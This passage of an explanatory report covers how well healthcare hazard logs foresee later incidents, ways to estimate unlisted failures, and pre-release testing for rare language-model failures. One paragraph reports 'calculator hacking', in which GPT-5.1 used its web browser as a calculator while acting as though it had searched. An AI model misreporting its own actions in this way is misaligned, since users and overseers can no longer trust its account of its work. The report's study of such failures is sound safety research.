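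In New York, Kapur and colleagues gave the incident database to the 15 staff who carried out the FMEA, as one of their sources. Shebl and colleagues recommend this practice, and it is sensible because it improves the list of hazards, but a list built from incidents can't be used to test whether the analysis would have foreseen them. Kessels-Habraken, Van der Schaaf and colleagues (2009), in *Integration of prospective and retrospective methods for risk analysis in hospitals*, also used incident reports in the prospective analyses on two units of a Dutch hospital. The analyses and the reports still differed on what the risks were and how large they were. The researchers concluded that one or both methods must be biased.

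### Reports collected after the list was fixed

The fairest test of prediction comes from a university hospital in Erlangen, Germany. In *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, Kornek, Lotter and colleagues (2024) began with a list of 23 failure modes identified in earlier meetings for external beam radiotherapy, in which a machine aims radiation at the patient from outside the body. They then compared the list with new staff reports collected from September 2022 to mid-December 2023.

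Staff submitted 304 reports, of which the researchers judged 133 relevant to the FMEA, including all six adverse events and 31 of the 32 near misses. A report counted as relevant if it described something that did or could expose a patient to radiation in an unintended way, whether or not the original FMEA had listed it. Ninety-one of the relevant reports matched one of the original failure modes. The other 42 did not, and the researchers used them to add 16 new failure modes to the list.

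The same data support several very different figures:

| What is counted | Matched | Total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 91 | 304 | 30% |
| Relevant reports | 91 | 133 | 68% |
| Relevant reports, without the most common failure | 23 | 65 | 35% |
| Distinct failure modes that staff reported | 11 | 27 | 41% |
| Adverse events | 5 | 6 | 83% |
| Relevant near misses | 17 | 31 | 55% |

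The first row understates how well the list did, because it counts complaints about time pressure and trivial faults that the list was never meant to cover. A single failure mode dominates the second row, although that row is the natural one to quote. In 68 reports, a healthy organ that the planners needed to protect from radiation was missing from the plan, wrongly labelled or wrongly outlined. The team had listed this failure and deserves credit for it. The remaining 65 relevant reports better show how the rest of the list performed, and only 23 of them matched a listed failure.

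The same entry accounts for 14 of the 17 near misses that matched. Of the other 17 near misses, only 3 were on the list. In seven of the 14 unforeseen near misses, staff created a second record for a patient who had already had radiotherapy. This could happen when someone mistyped a date of birth and the search failed to find the original record. The earlier treatment might then go unnoticed, and the hospital had no standard check for duplicates.

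The way staff reported incidents may have raised the list's coverage somewhat, though nobody measured by how much. The reporting screen showed a button for each known failure mode at that step, and staff whose problem was not shown had to choose "create a new issue". They may have reported the failures they saw on the screen more readily than those they had to describe themselves. Staff in a hurry skipped a long list of buttons and filed a new issue, which would have lowered coverage, but a safety officer later linked these reports to the right entries.

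Matching by cause would have been stricter, but only 65 of the 133 relevant reports (49 per cent) gave any information about a possible cause. The researchers could tell which failure had occurred in most cases, but in about half they could not have told from the report alone whether the team had foreseen its cause.

Kornek and colleagues compare their result with that of Yang and colleagues, but they mistakenly report that FMEA identified 13 of the 33 near misses in the earlier study. It identified 20 and missed 13, as Gilmore and Rowbottom correctly report. With the correct figure, the German study's rate for near misses, 55 per cent, is slightly lower than the American study's 61 per cent.

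### Did the scores rank the right hazards?

A team rarely has time to deal with every hazard it lists, so it also matters which ones it puts first. In FMEA, teams usually rank hazards by the risk priority number, which is the product of the scores for severity, occurrence (how often the failure happens) and detectability. Confusingly, a high detectability score means the failure is hard to detect.

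Because the scores are only ranks, multiplying them can put hazards in a strange order. The lung team scored treating the wrong patient at 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 2 for detectability. The product was 40, which ranked it 31st out of 36. The missed images, which the team added later, scored 64, so they have a higher priority by this measure than treating the wrong patient.

Relabeling the top of the severity scale from 10 to 20 keeps every severity in the same order, so the new scale ranks severities as well as the old one. But the wrong-patient hazard now scores 80 and ranks above the missed-image hazard, so the original order of the two hazards depended partly on the labels.

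Multiplying the scores can still misrank failures when the scales are better spaced. Kapur and colleagues used logarithmic scales, on which each step up multiplies the quantity by some factor instead of adding a fixed amount. Suppose each step doubles the quantity on both the occurrence and severity scales. A failure with an occurrence of 9 and a severity of 1 then has an expected harm proportional to 2⁹ × 2¹ = 1,024, while one with an occurrence of 5 and a severity of 4 has 2⁵ × 2⁴ = 512. Yet multiplying the scores gives 9 for the first and 20 for the second. On such scales a team should add the scores, which gives 10 and 9 and puts the two failures in the right order.

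Shebl and colleagues describe further faults, drawing on an engineering critique. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as products. The three highest are 1,000, 900 and 810, so a gap of 90 or 100 points at the top may reflect a single step on one scale. The numbers 60, 72 and 120 can each arise in 24 ways, so very different hazards can share a score.

Gilmore and Rowbottom propose writing the three scores side by side as a three-digit code. They subtract 1 from each score so that it fits in one digit. The wrong patient becomes 911, with 9 for severity, 1 for occurrence and 1 for detectability, and ranks joint third. Only four of the ten highest entries under this system were also in the top ten by risk priority number. The code keeps catastrophic errors near the top of the list, but it has its own bias. Because severity always comes first, a failure of severity 9 that almost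 never happens outranks one of severity 8 that happens every week.

The scores in either system are also unreliable. Before the lung team met to discuss them, its members disagreed by more than five points on at least one score for 17 of the 34 original failure modes. Much of this disagreement arose because people imagined different versions of the same failure. When an oncologist outlines the tumour wrongly, for example, the error may be large and fairly easy to spot, or small and nearly invisible. The team first assumed a large error and scored the entry 120. Rescoring it later for a subtler error, which was less severe but more frequent and harder to detect, doubled the score to 240.

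### What the incidents say about the ranking

Five failure modes accounted for 18 of the 25 lung incidents that matched the list. Two of the five ranked ninth and tenth by risk priority number, and the other three ranked lower.

This does not prove the ranking wrong. Incident reports are a particularly weak test of a score that rises when failures are hard to see, because staff cannot report what they do not notice. The top three entries all had the maximum detectability score of 10, meaning that staff would be very unlikely to notice the failure. The first was unnecessarily coaching a patient's breathing during a scan, which can make the tumour move more and enlarge the area treated.

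Shebl and colleagues tested the scores more directly by comparing the teams' severity and probability ratings for the matched failures with those of the staff who had reported the incidents. The teams expected most of the failures to recur at least once a month, whereas the reporters mostly expected them about once a year. Most of the teams' severity scores were between 5 and 7 out of 10, while the reporters recorded no harm or minor harm. The correlation between the two groups' ratings was not statistically significant for either severity or probability.

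The paper gives those correlations as 0.42 for severity and 0.77 for probability. A correlation of 0.77 is normally strong, and with 13 pairs of scores it would be statistically significant. Either the researchers had far fewer pairs, perhaps because several incidents shared a failure mode, or the printed figures are not correlation coefficients. Either way, the figures don't show that the teams' scores were unrelated to the reporters'. The difference in severity may also matter less than it seems to, because the teams were imagining how bad a failure could be, while the reporters had seen the outcome.

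The German researchers checked only how often failures occurred. They used a statistical test that is repeated as reports come in and stops once the evidence favours one rate over another. After ten months, the test showed that the problem with healthy organs happened at least once a month, whereas the experts had estimated several times a year. That raised its risk priority number by a third, and the department revised its procedures and training. There were too few reports of the other failures to challenge the experts' estimates. Experts in England had expected failures more often than the reports suggested, while those in Germany had expected the most common one less often. Under-reporting could explain the English result but not the German one.

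### Were the missed failures less important?

A list that misses a third of incidents would be less worrying if the missing ones were trivial, and Yang and colleagues found some evidence that they were. When they scored the 13 near misses that their list had left out, these fell in the lower half of all the failures by risk priority number, and their severity was significantly lower (p = 0.02). Results were similar in the lung study, where the four failure modes that the team added afterwards scored 64, 12, 4 and 2. All but the first concerned a delay to treatment.

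*Validating FMEA Against Incident Learning Data* (2014), an earlier conference abstract on the same planning study, reports that the department's own system had rated 3 of the 13 missed events as severe or critical. Missed events can therefore be less severe on average and still include a few dangerous ones, which matter most. The abstract also places the 13 in the middle half of the ranking, not the lower half. The counts of failures and near misses are identical in both versions, so the team presumably revised the scores in between.

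In the Erlangen data, the 16 new failure modes had much the same risk priority numbers as the original 23 (p = 0.954), so there is no sign that the new ones were less risky. The duplicate patient record scored highest of the new ones, at 8 × 5 × 8 = 320. It could have led to a patient receiving too much radiation because nobody knew about an earlier course.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers selected and scored the failures. Kornek and colleagues set aside reports with negligible effects before looking for new failure modes, which excluded the trivial omissions that lowered the averages elsewhere. They also scored each failure by its worst plausible outcome, even if staff had caught it in time. Their result suggests that once a department ignores delays and minor nuisances, the failures missing from its list are about as serious as those on it. The result comes from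 one department and relies on risk priority numbers, which are flawed, but it is more relevant to anyone mainly concerned with harm to patients.

### No direct test for health IT

These studies are about medicines and radiotherapy. No published study appears to have compared the hazard log of a health IT product with the incidents that followed its launch. Manufacturers or hospitals may have done so privately, since under the English standards they should keep a log and monitor the system in use. Only partial substitutes for such a comparison are public.

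One early project gathered most of what is needed to compare a hazard analysis with later incidents. *Medication Error Reduction, Technologies, and Human Factors Final Report* (Carayon and Wetterneck, 2006) describes how a hospital in Wisconsin introduced smart infusion pumps, which check each programmed dose against limits in a built-in drug library. A team of 22 spent 46 hours in meetings on an HFMEA of the pumps, which took about 600 hours of staff time in total. The researchers also collected event reports from before and after the pumps arrived. However, they aimed to find out whether errors fell and whether the analysis had helped, not to check each later event against the list of hazards. They report few pump-related errors, which is what good foresight followed by good controls should produce, but this would also have left few events to compare with the list.

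*Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues, 2026) reports eight FMEAs that teams in a Finnish children's department carried out during 2024. Two concerned health IT, one covering a new electronic patient record in intensive care and the other an app for patients. The analysis of the patient record was modest, with three people identifying seven failure modes in three hours. One precaution they chose was to have someone with extra training in the new system on every shift. Magrabi's scheme for classifying health IT problems has 24 categories, so a list of seven entries must either be very broad or leave many of them out. The study reports the scores and planned actions but does not compare the lists with later incidents, so it shows that busy staff can use the method but not whether the method finds what will go wrong.

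The closest attempt at matching is *Assessing STAMP EMR with Electronic Medical Record Related Incident Reports* (2017). STAMP is the theory of accidents behind STPA. The researchers used a general STAMP model of electronic record systems to code reports from a US database of medical device problems. They could code every report, but the model was not specific to any one hospital's system, and the contributing factors formed clusters as broad as "clinical management issues". A hospital could not have used matches that broad to decide what to fix in its own system.

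The German radiotherapy study offers a more concrete hint, because several of the 16 failures that its experienced team had not listed involved software or data. Besides the duplicate records, two systems kept separate databases whose tumour labels had to agree, and a mix-up could lead to the wrong tumour being treated. An identity check might refresh too slowly to stop a machine from starting on the next patient. A deep-learning model that the department used for research outlined a metastasis that doctors had already treated, and staff who trusted it might have irradiated the same place twice. These failures are too few to yield a rate for health IT, but they resemble the hidden dependencies that investigators found in American record systems.

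Incidents would also be harder to count in a proper comparison for health IT. *Why health information technology safety problems remain invisible* points out that reporting systems were designed for distinct events with an identifiable error and visible harm. Many software problems are ambiguous, keep recurring or have no immediate consequence, and clinicians may put up with them without thinking of them as incidents. An omitted antibiotic dose at least leaves a gap on a drug chart, but a record system that slows everyone down a little, or sometimes shows an out-of-date result, may leave nothing for a researcher to match with the hazard log.

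Potts and colleagues compared two lists for the warfarin service. This approach relies less on reports, but it cannot show how many of the incidents that later occurred either list had included. Of the studies here, only the one in Erlangen counted matches between a finished list and later reports, and it began with 23 failure modes in a single department.

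## Can we estimate how many failures are still unlisted?

Nobody can calculate coverage figures until incidents have happened, but a team about to launch a system would like to know now how much its list leaves out. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake from the few they catch. Statisticians have developed several methods for this problem, and some of them also work for hazards, within limits.

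### Two lists for one clinic

The simplest method needs two separate searches of the same system. Potts and colleagues had two groups search the London warfarin service for hazards on the same day, without hearing each other's ideas. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, and the same facilitators led both groups through the same diagram of the clinic's tasks. The SWIFT group found 61 hazards in two hours, and the HFMEA group found 72 in six hours.

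| | SWIFT list | HFMEA list |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards found | 61 | 72 |
| Fully matched on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly matched on the other list | 11 | 14 |
| Not on the other list | 33 | 42 |

The numbers of matches differ slightly because one group sometimes split a hazard that the other had written as a single entry. Even counting partial matches, less than half of either list appeared in the other. Agreement varied by task. For measuring how fast the patient's blood clots, each group listed 5 hazards, and 4 of them matched. For scheduling appointments, the groups listed 5 and 13 hazards, and none fully matched.

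The HFMEA and SWIFT groups agreed no better on the serious hazards. The HFMEA group gave its highest risk rating to 12 of the hazards it wanted to take further. None of the 12 fully matched a hazard on the SWIFT list, and seven had no match at all, including losing track of patients who miss appointments.

Both groups also largely missed poor communication with general practitioners and other services, which the service already knew from investigations of past incidents to be a key danger. The diagram covered only tasks under the clinic's direct control, so the facilitators' questions never led to this topic. The HFMEA group raised patients' understanding of their treatment but "parked" the topic because it did not fit the steps, and it never reached the final list. Neither group mentioned needle safety, or that the electronic record might differ from the paper record patients carry. Nine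 of the ten participants nevertheless thought their workshop had identified the most serious hazards.

The groups differed in method, time and people, so we cannot tell from this study which of these caused the disagreement. But two teams using the same method agreed no better. The hospital teams that analysed vancomycin and gentamicin for Shebl and colleagues both used FMEA, and each listed about 50 failures. Only 17 were on both lists, or 34 per cent of each. *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) reports that one team listed 21 causes and the other 32, with 10 in common, and that the teams did not agree on the five most important failures. Much of the difference between hazard lists therefore seems to come from who is on the team.

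### What neither group found

Ecologists call the two-search method capture-recapture. They net some fish, mark and release them, then net again. If a third of the second catch carries marks, the first catch was probably about a third of the fish in the lake.

To apply this to the clinic, count each partial match as half a match. The SWIFT group then found 23 of the 72 hazards on the HFMEA list, or 32 per cent. If it was just as good at finding all the other hazards, its 61 entries are 32 per cent of the total, which comes to about 191. A version by the statistician Douglas Chapman corrects a bias in small samples:

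(61 + 1) × (72 + 1) ÷ (23 + 1) − 1 ≈ 188

Potts and colleagues give 190, presumably because the number of matches depends slightly on which list one counts from. The two lists together contain 61 + 72 − 23 = 110 different hazards, so about 80 were on neither list.

That figure is rough. The usual formula for sampling error gives a range of about 140 to 235 for the total, and the treatment of partial matches matters about as much:

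| Partial matches count as | Matches | Estimated total | On at least one list | On neither list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No match | 16 | 265 | 117 | 148 |
| Half a match | 23 | 188 | 110 | 78 |
| A full match | 30 | 145 | 103 | 42 |

The calculation assumes that the two searches were independent. If something leads both groups to the same hazards, their lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. The clinic's groups used the same diagram, most of their members had the same employer, and their shared facilitators had already heard the SWIFT group's answers when they ran the HFMEA workshop. The estimate is too high if something leads the groups to different hazards, such as methods that direct attention to different parts of the work, because the lists then overlap too little.

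The formula also assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find. Suppose a system has 100 obvious hazards, each of which a group has a 50 per cent chance of finding, and 100 obscure ones, each with a 5 per cent chance. Each group will list about 55 hazards, and about 25 will be on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 120 when the true number is 200. By that estimate, about 35 hazards are missing from both lists, but in fact about 115 are missing, and about 90 of those are obscure.

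Finally, the set of hazards has to stay fixed. If one group examines a system before a change and another examines it afterward, they will find fewer hazards in common because the system is different, and the estimate will be too high. This was not a problem for workshops held on one day. The method also assumes that the number of hazards is finite, which is doubtful for a language model.

The estimate of 188 is probably too low for the warfarin service as a whole, because a hazard outside the diagram had almost no chance of appearing on either list. The estimated 80 missing hazards therefore do not include most of the communication problems with other services.

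The two antibiotic teams listed 83 failures between them. The same formula estimates a total of about 143, so they missed about 60. One of these was the omitted dose, the failure that staff at those hospitals reported most often. The formula estimates only how many hazards are missing, so it could not have shown that this one mattered much more than the others.

### The chance that the next failure is new

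Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) make the same point about software in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, noting that ten defects in an obscure menu threaten fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. They prefer to estimate how likely a user is to encounter a defect that testing has not revealed, using a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing.

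The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of an unseen type is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of failures observed. If we remove one failure from the sample, its type will be missing from the rest only if that type occurred exactly once. The share of failures for which this is true is therefore a reasonable guide to the chance that the next failure will be of a new type.

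Suppose a general practice checks a random selection of its AI scribe's notes and finds 200 errors. Most are of types that occur repeatedly, such as misheard drug names, but six types occur only once. The estimated chance that the next error will be of an unlisted type is 6 ÷ 200, or 3 per cent. If the scribe makes 20,000 errors a year, about 600 of them will be of types missing from a list based on the sample. Those 600 could all be of different types, or of a few types that keep recurring. The figure of 600 applies only if the practice never updates its list, because each new type it adds reduces the chance that the next error will be unlisted.

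Six is a small number and could easily have been four or eight by chance, which would give 400 or 800 errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a mathematical guarantee for the Good-Turing estimate that holds whatever the mix of types, but the range it gives is much wider. With 200 errors and 95 per cent confidence, the true share is within about 36 percentage points of the estimate, so anywhere from 0 to 39 per cent. To guarantee an estimate within one percentage point, the practice would need about 257,000 errors.

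Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas describe the estimate as a conservative upper bound, but it is conservative only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects and 50 encounters with users, the estimate averaged 8.1 per cent and the true chance averaged 7.7 per cent, yet the estimate was below the true chance in 43 per cent of samples. Anyone who needs a real upper limit has to add a margin.

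The estimate also depends on how finely people sort the failures. If the practice files its six one-off errors under broader headings that already have other entries, the estimate drops to zero, though the scribe is no safer.

Incident reports are a poor basis for this calculation. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that most defects are reported at most once, however many users encounter them. This makes common defects look rare and raises the estimate. Unnoticed errors lower it because they are never counted. The practice therefore has to check notes at random and record every error, including familiar ones that staff would no longer report.

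The estimate can also be too low when developers recalculate it after each test and stop as soon as it looks low enough, because they will sometimes stop after a lucky run. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) devised an upper limit that remains valid however often the developer checks it. They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, using a language model to judge which sessions had failed and grouping the failures into 538 categories by similarity.

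At the start of testing, when every failure is new, the chance that a session would reveal a new kind of failure was about 15 per cent. It took about 3,000 sessions, on average, to establish with 95 per cent confidence that the chance had fallen below 10 per cent. Progress was slow partly because the researchers divided the failures so finely. At most 1,033 sessions failed, so the average category contained fewer than two failed sessions.

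The method also lets a developer count a failure as new only if the fixes already in place would not prevent it. This definition suits hazard logs better, and with it the method estimates how often failures with no match by control will occur.

None of these versions accounts for severity, so a misspelt name and a fatal dose each count as one failure. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm if a failure too rare to appear in the sample could be catastrophic.

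### When testing finds nothing

If a listed hazard produces no failures in *n* independent tests, its true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95 per cent confidence. This is known as the rule of three. A failure with probability *p* in each test has probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ of never occurring in *n* tests. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

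Building on a 1983 paper on this problem, Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that it takes 299 tests with no failures to rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent. A practice that checks 300 notes and finds none in the wrong patient's record can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 in 100. If the practice produces 50,000 notes a year, up to 500 could still end up in the wrong record.

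The rule covers one kind of failure at a time, which can mislead when there are many kinds. Suppose a scribe has 1,000 different faults, each affecting one note in 10,000. A check of 300 notes will miss nearly all of these faults, and the rule of three will give a rate below 1 per cent for each one missed. Together, though, the faults affect about one note in ten, so the practice would find about 30 errors, almost all different. The Good-Turing method, using the number of notes as the divisor instead of the number of errors, gives 30 ÷ 300. This is a correct estimate of the chance that the next note contains a new kind of error, about 10 per cent.

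A test that finds no failures is also weaker evidence about rare failures than about common ones. Kaur considers a test of 520 harmful requests, the size of a well-known public set. If the model refuses them all, the odds of a 1 per cent failure rate over a 0.5 per cent one fall by a factor of about 14. The odds of a 0.1 per cent rate over a 0.05 per cent one fall by less than a quarter. A hospital worried about a fault that affects one note in 100,000 would learn almost nothing from a test of this size.

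### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A language model may receive billions of queries after being tested on a few thousand, so developers have looked for ways to get more information from each test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often a model would misbehave if asked the same query many times, instead of only recording whether it misbehaves once. A few queries have far higher probabilities of misbehavior than the rest, and the researchers found that these highest probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows.

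An invented example shows how the forecast works. Suppose the worst query in a typical hundred gets dangerous instructions out of the model once in 10⁶ attempts, and the worst in a thousand does so once in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, it reaches about 2.7 for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.8 for the worst in 100,000. That last query would get dangerous instructions about once in 60 attempts, far more often than any query in the test. Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten highest probabilities in their test set.

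The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Of all their forecasts for the worst query, 72 per cent were that close, and about a third were too low, which is the more dangerous error. They extrapolated to at most a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, so the results do not show that the trend continues to billions of queries.

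Estimating such small probabilities normally takes many attempts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the number by a factor of 10 to 20. They altered the model so that it misbehaved more often, collected answers from the altered version, and weighted each answer by how much more or less likely the original model would be to give it. Single attempts can also be misleading. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took only its most probable reply. When they made 10,000 attempts at each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them.

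Other researchers have since developed more precise estimates for individual events, for example in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). But all these methods require someone to first name the behaviour and write a test that recognises it. They can make the likelihood score of a hazard already in the log more accurate, but they don't reveal which hazards are missing.

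*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI method that can find unlisted failures. The researchers take real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, remove the last reply and have the new model write its own. An automated audit then searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. Because the conversations are ordinary, nobody has to think of a failure in advance to provoke it. The researchers found that the audit would have caught the one significant new misbehaviour they know of in the models they studied. In this misbehaviour, which they call calculator hacking, GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This is limited evidence that the audit would find other failures, because the researchers made the check after the model's release and the behaviour was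 fairly common.

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted that no new type of misbehaviour would occur at a rate of about 0.003 per cent or more. They audited about 700,000 samples from real use and found none. The rule of three would have given a limit of roughly 0.0004 per cent (3 ÷ 700,000), about seven times lower. They set a higher limit because they assumed the audit would reliably detect a type only if it appeared at least ten times, and because they allowed for up to ten unknown types. If the audit can miss a type that appears more often than that, even the higher limit may be too low.

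Even large simulations usually miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) cites this limitation as a reason to develop methods specifically for rare events.

### When the use or the model changes

All these estimates assume that future errors will resemble those in the sample. Suppose the practice with the 3 per cent estimate starts using its scribe in a new clinic, which accounts for a fifth of next year's errors. If half the errors there are of unlisted types, the overall unlisted share is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 50 = 12.4 per cent. Out of 20,000 errors, 2,480 would then be unlisted, compared with the 600 implied by the 3 per cent estimate. The practice could not have predicted this increase from the original 200 errors.

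Li and colleagues' method can correct for a difference between test use and later use if the developer knows exactly what the difference is. For example, a practice that tests three times its normal share of children's consultations can give less weight to the errors it finds in them. But the test must include every kind of use that will occur later. If it contains no consultations through an interpreter, it yields no errors from them to reweight. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good-Turing estimate to cover conditions with too little data as well as those with none, but it too needs a sample of the relevant use.

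Jones and colleagues do not study changes in the queries, and they note that attackers may adapt their requests to the model. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, even with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A forecast based on the right topics could therefore still fail because users phrase their questions differently.

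Williams and colleagues measured how much the choice of conversations affects forecasts of known misbehaviours. Their forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations and 2.44 with a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute this mainly to differences between their simulation software and the live system. A hospital that tests a scribe outside its real record system could make the same mistake, even with perfectly representative consultations.

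A new version of the model can invalidate every estimate. Some old faults disappear, others become more common and new ones appear, often without any change the user can see. The practice's 300 clean notes, and any capture-recapture estimate based on two hazard lists from before the update, then apply only to the old version and leave out any hazard the update introduced. The practice has to sample notes from the new version before it can quote any of these figures again.

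## Why do hazard logs leave out failures that could have been foreseen?

Some failures missing from hazard lists were common knowledge, such as the missed doses that neither antibiotic team listed. Either the method made these failures easy to overlook, or the teams did not apply it properly. Time and training can help teams apply a method properly, but if the method itself is flawed, they will still miss the same failures.

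### Failures the method hides

Every analysis needs a boundary, which can be hard to draw. *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (Liberati, Martin and colleagues, 2023) is a study of clinical teams at nine NHS hospital sites that tried to write safety cases for whole care pathways, such as the treatment of sepsis in an emergency department. Despite training, the teams struggled to decide where a pathway began and ended. A pathway typically included dozens of technologies and procedures. The teams could assess these one at a time, but found it much harder to work out how they might affect one another.

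A team with one afternoon to identify hazards has to keep the scope of its analysis narrow. Thirty components form 435 pairs (30 × 29 ÷ 2), so spending five minutes on each pair would take about 36 hours, and the team would still not have considered any failure that involves three components.

A hazard log with a tight boundary leaves out whatever happens between services. If a hospital's log covers writing and sending discharge letters, and a general practice's log covers dealing with the letters it receives, a letter that is sent but never arrives falls outside both logs, even if both teams worked carefully. The groups at the warfarin clinic missed most communication problems with other services for a similar reason. In health IT, too, clinicians and engineers told Habli and colleagues that defining the system and its setting is often the hardest part of the process, and they also found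 too little detail on connections to outside systems.

Inside the boundary, the team works through a map of the steps staff are supposed to take, so people tend to imagine someone doing each step badly. For "give the antibiotic", they think of the wrong drug, the wrong dose or the wrong route. They are less likely to imagine that nobody gives it. Delays are even easier to overlook because much of the waiting happens between the steps. Suppose a dose depends on a blood test that passes from a nurse to a porter, a laboratory, a doctor and a pharmacist. If each of the five starts an hour late, the patient gets the dose five hours late, even though everyone has done their step correctly.

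Familiarity may also keep delays off the list. Habli and colleagues found that clinicians regarded many of the events that engineers called hazards, such as a delay in providing care, as "quality issues", meaning things that happened often and that staff expected to put right. A nurse who deals with late doses every day may not think of them when asked about hazards. That would explain how the most frequently reported failure could be missing from a list that experienced staff had drawn up.

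Some dangers affect the whole process rather than one step. If nurses share a login because signing in is slow, the record may show the wrong person giving a drug, and staff can act under someone else's permissions. The facilitator never asks about this because logging in is not a step in giving a medicine. A group that does raise such a topic may still set it aside, as one of the warfarin groups did with patients' understanding of their treatment.

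A good facilitator can compensate for part of this by asking "What if nobody does this?" and "What if it happens late?" at every step, and by keeping half an hour at the end for dangers that affect the whole process. *A Structured Methodology for Systematically Describing Health Informatics Hazards* (White, 2019) describes an existing technique that puts words such as "no", "late" and "wrong" in front of each item of information. The antibiotic teams could therefore have found missed doses without a new method. Setting the boundary is harder, because every service the team includes adds interactions to check.

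### Late, borrowed and generic

For their 2018 study, Habli and colleagues held three one-day workshops with 34 people who developed, deployed or assessed health software. NHS Digital, then the national body for health service IT, chose the participants for their expertise. Five NHS Digital safety specialists also reviewed the safety case reports for 20 systems, including electronic prescribing, health records and maternity care.

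The study found that hazard logs were widely used and that clinicians were closely involved. But participants said staff did the analyses at the last minute, treated them as a "tick box exercise", and often left them to one clinician instead of a team. Hazards found that late are hard to remove. A manufacturer can redesign a confusing screen before launch, but afterwards a hospital usually has to rely on training and workarounds. Training was the most common control in the study, although participants generally considered it weak.

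Care organisations often started from the manufacturer's log because they assumed the manufacturer had more expertise and resources. This is sensible if they then adapt the log, but participants reported that hazards were "often lifted from other documents". A borrowed log is particularly likely to miss failures that depend on local decisions. In the case of the girl who received too much blood thinner, a manufacturer could have listed a child's overdose as a hazard, but only the hospital knew it had extended its adult prescribing software to children.

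Local knowledge is also hard to collect. One clinician remarked that if you asked 24 clinicians about electronic prescribing, you would get 24 different answers. The people who took part in an analysis were often those who were available or keen, not necessarily those who knew the work best.

Few teams had data on how likely each harm was. Participants said that usually nobody knew how many prescriptions or records a given number of failures had come from. The teams relied on their own judgement, often without writing down their reasons. Some started with an overall risk rating in mind and then looked for a severity and likelihood to support it. A team working this way has little reason to look for hazards that would change the rating.

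Habli and colleagues blame how organisations carry out the process, not the method of listing hazards and controlling their risks. Their evidence supports the criticism of practice, but it cannot rule out faults in the method because they did not compare the logs with later incidents. Some of the difficulties they report, especially with varied clinical work and connected systems, would remain even if every team started the process early.

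### Hazards that people leave unwritten

A log may also omit a failure that someone foresaw but did not write down. Liberati and colleagues' observation notes describe a meeting where staff discussed changes they would have liked to make. They knew that some were impossible, so they "didn't even bother to write them down". These were remedies rather than hazards, but a team could easily leave out a hazard it cannot fix for the same reason.

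Some senior leaders feared that recording a hazard would oblige the board to act on it and draw money away from problems already hurting patients. One compared this with road crossings, which get funding only after someone has died. These leaders were discussing clinical pathways, for which no regulator required a complete account. Hospitals keeping a hazard log for software may feel less free to leave hazards out, but they have the same limited budgets.

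Coverage figures understate a team's foresight when the team discusses hazards but doesn't record them. If a team discussed ten hazards and recorded seven, a researcher who sees only the log will conclude that the team failed to foresee the other three. The team needed a way to record hazards it could not yet control, rather than more time to brainstorm.

### How teams word their hazards

White, a safety engineer at NHS Digital, examined 54 hazard descriptions from logs that manufacturers and care organisations had submitted over eight years. He divides the path to harm into four parts. In one of his examples, software fails to save a patient's allergy in the national summary record (the cause), so a prescriber sees no allergy (the effect). A nurse then gives the patient a drug they are allergic to (the hazard), and the patient has a severe reaction (the harm).

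Of the 54 descriptions, 20 gave only a cause, 27 gave only an effect and 2 gave both. None described a hazard or a harm as White defines them. Even when he also read each hazard's name and clinical impact field, he found harm to a patient in only 2 of the 54 entries. One typical wording was "loss of N3 connection", which referred to the health service's broadband network at the time.

White defines a hazard more strictly than the standards do; under their definition, a lost connection could count as a potential source of harm. He also applies his definition inconsistently. In a survey for the same thesis, he treated a wrong score from a heart-risk calculator as the hazard, but in his framework the wrong score is an effect, and the hazard is the treatment that the patient then does or does not receive. All seven respondents chose the correct definition of a hazard, but none of the five who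 then sorted four events into causes, controls, hazards and accidents matched White's answers on all four. The survey is far too small to generalise from, but it suggests that knowing the definition is not enough to apply it. The finding that only 2 of 54 entries mentioned harm is more reliable because it depends less on his definitions.

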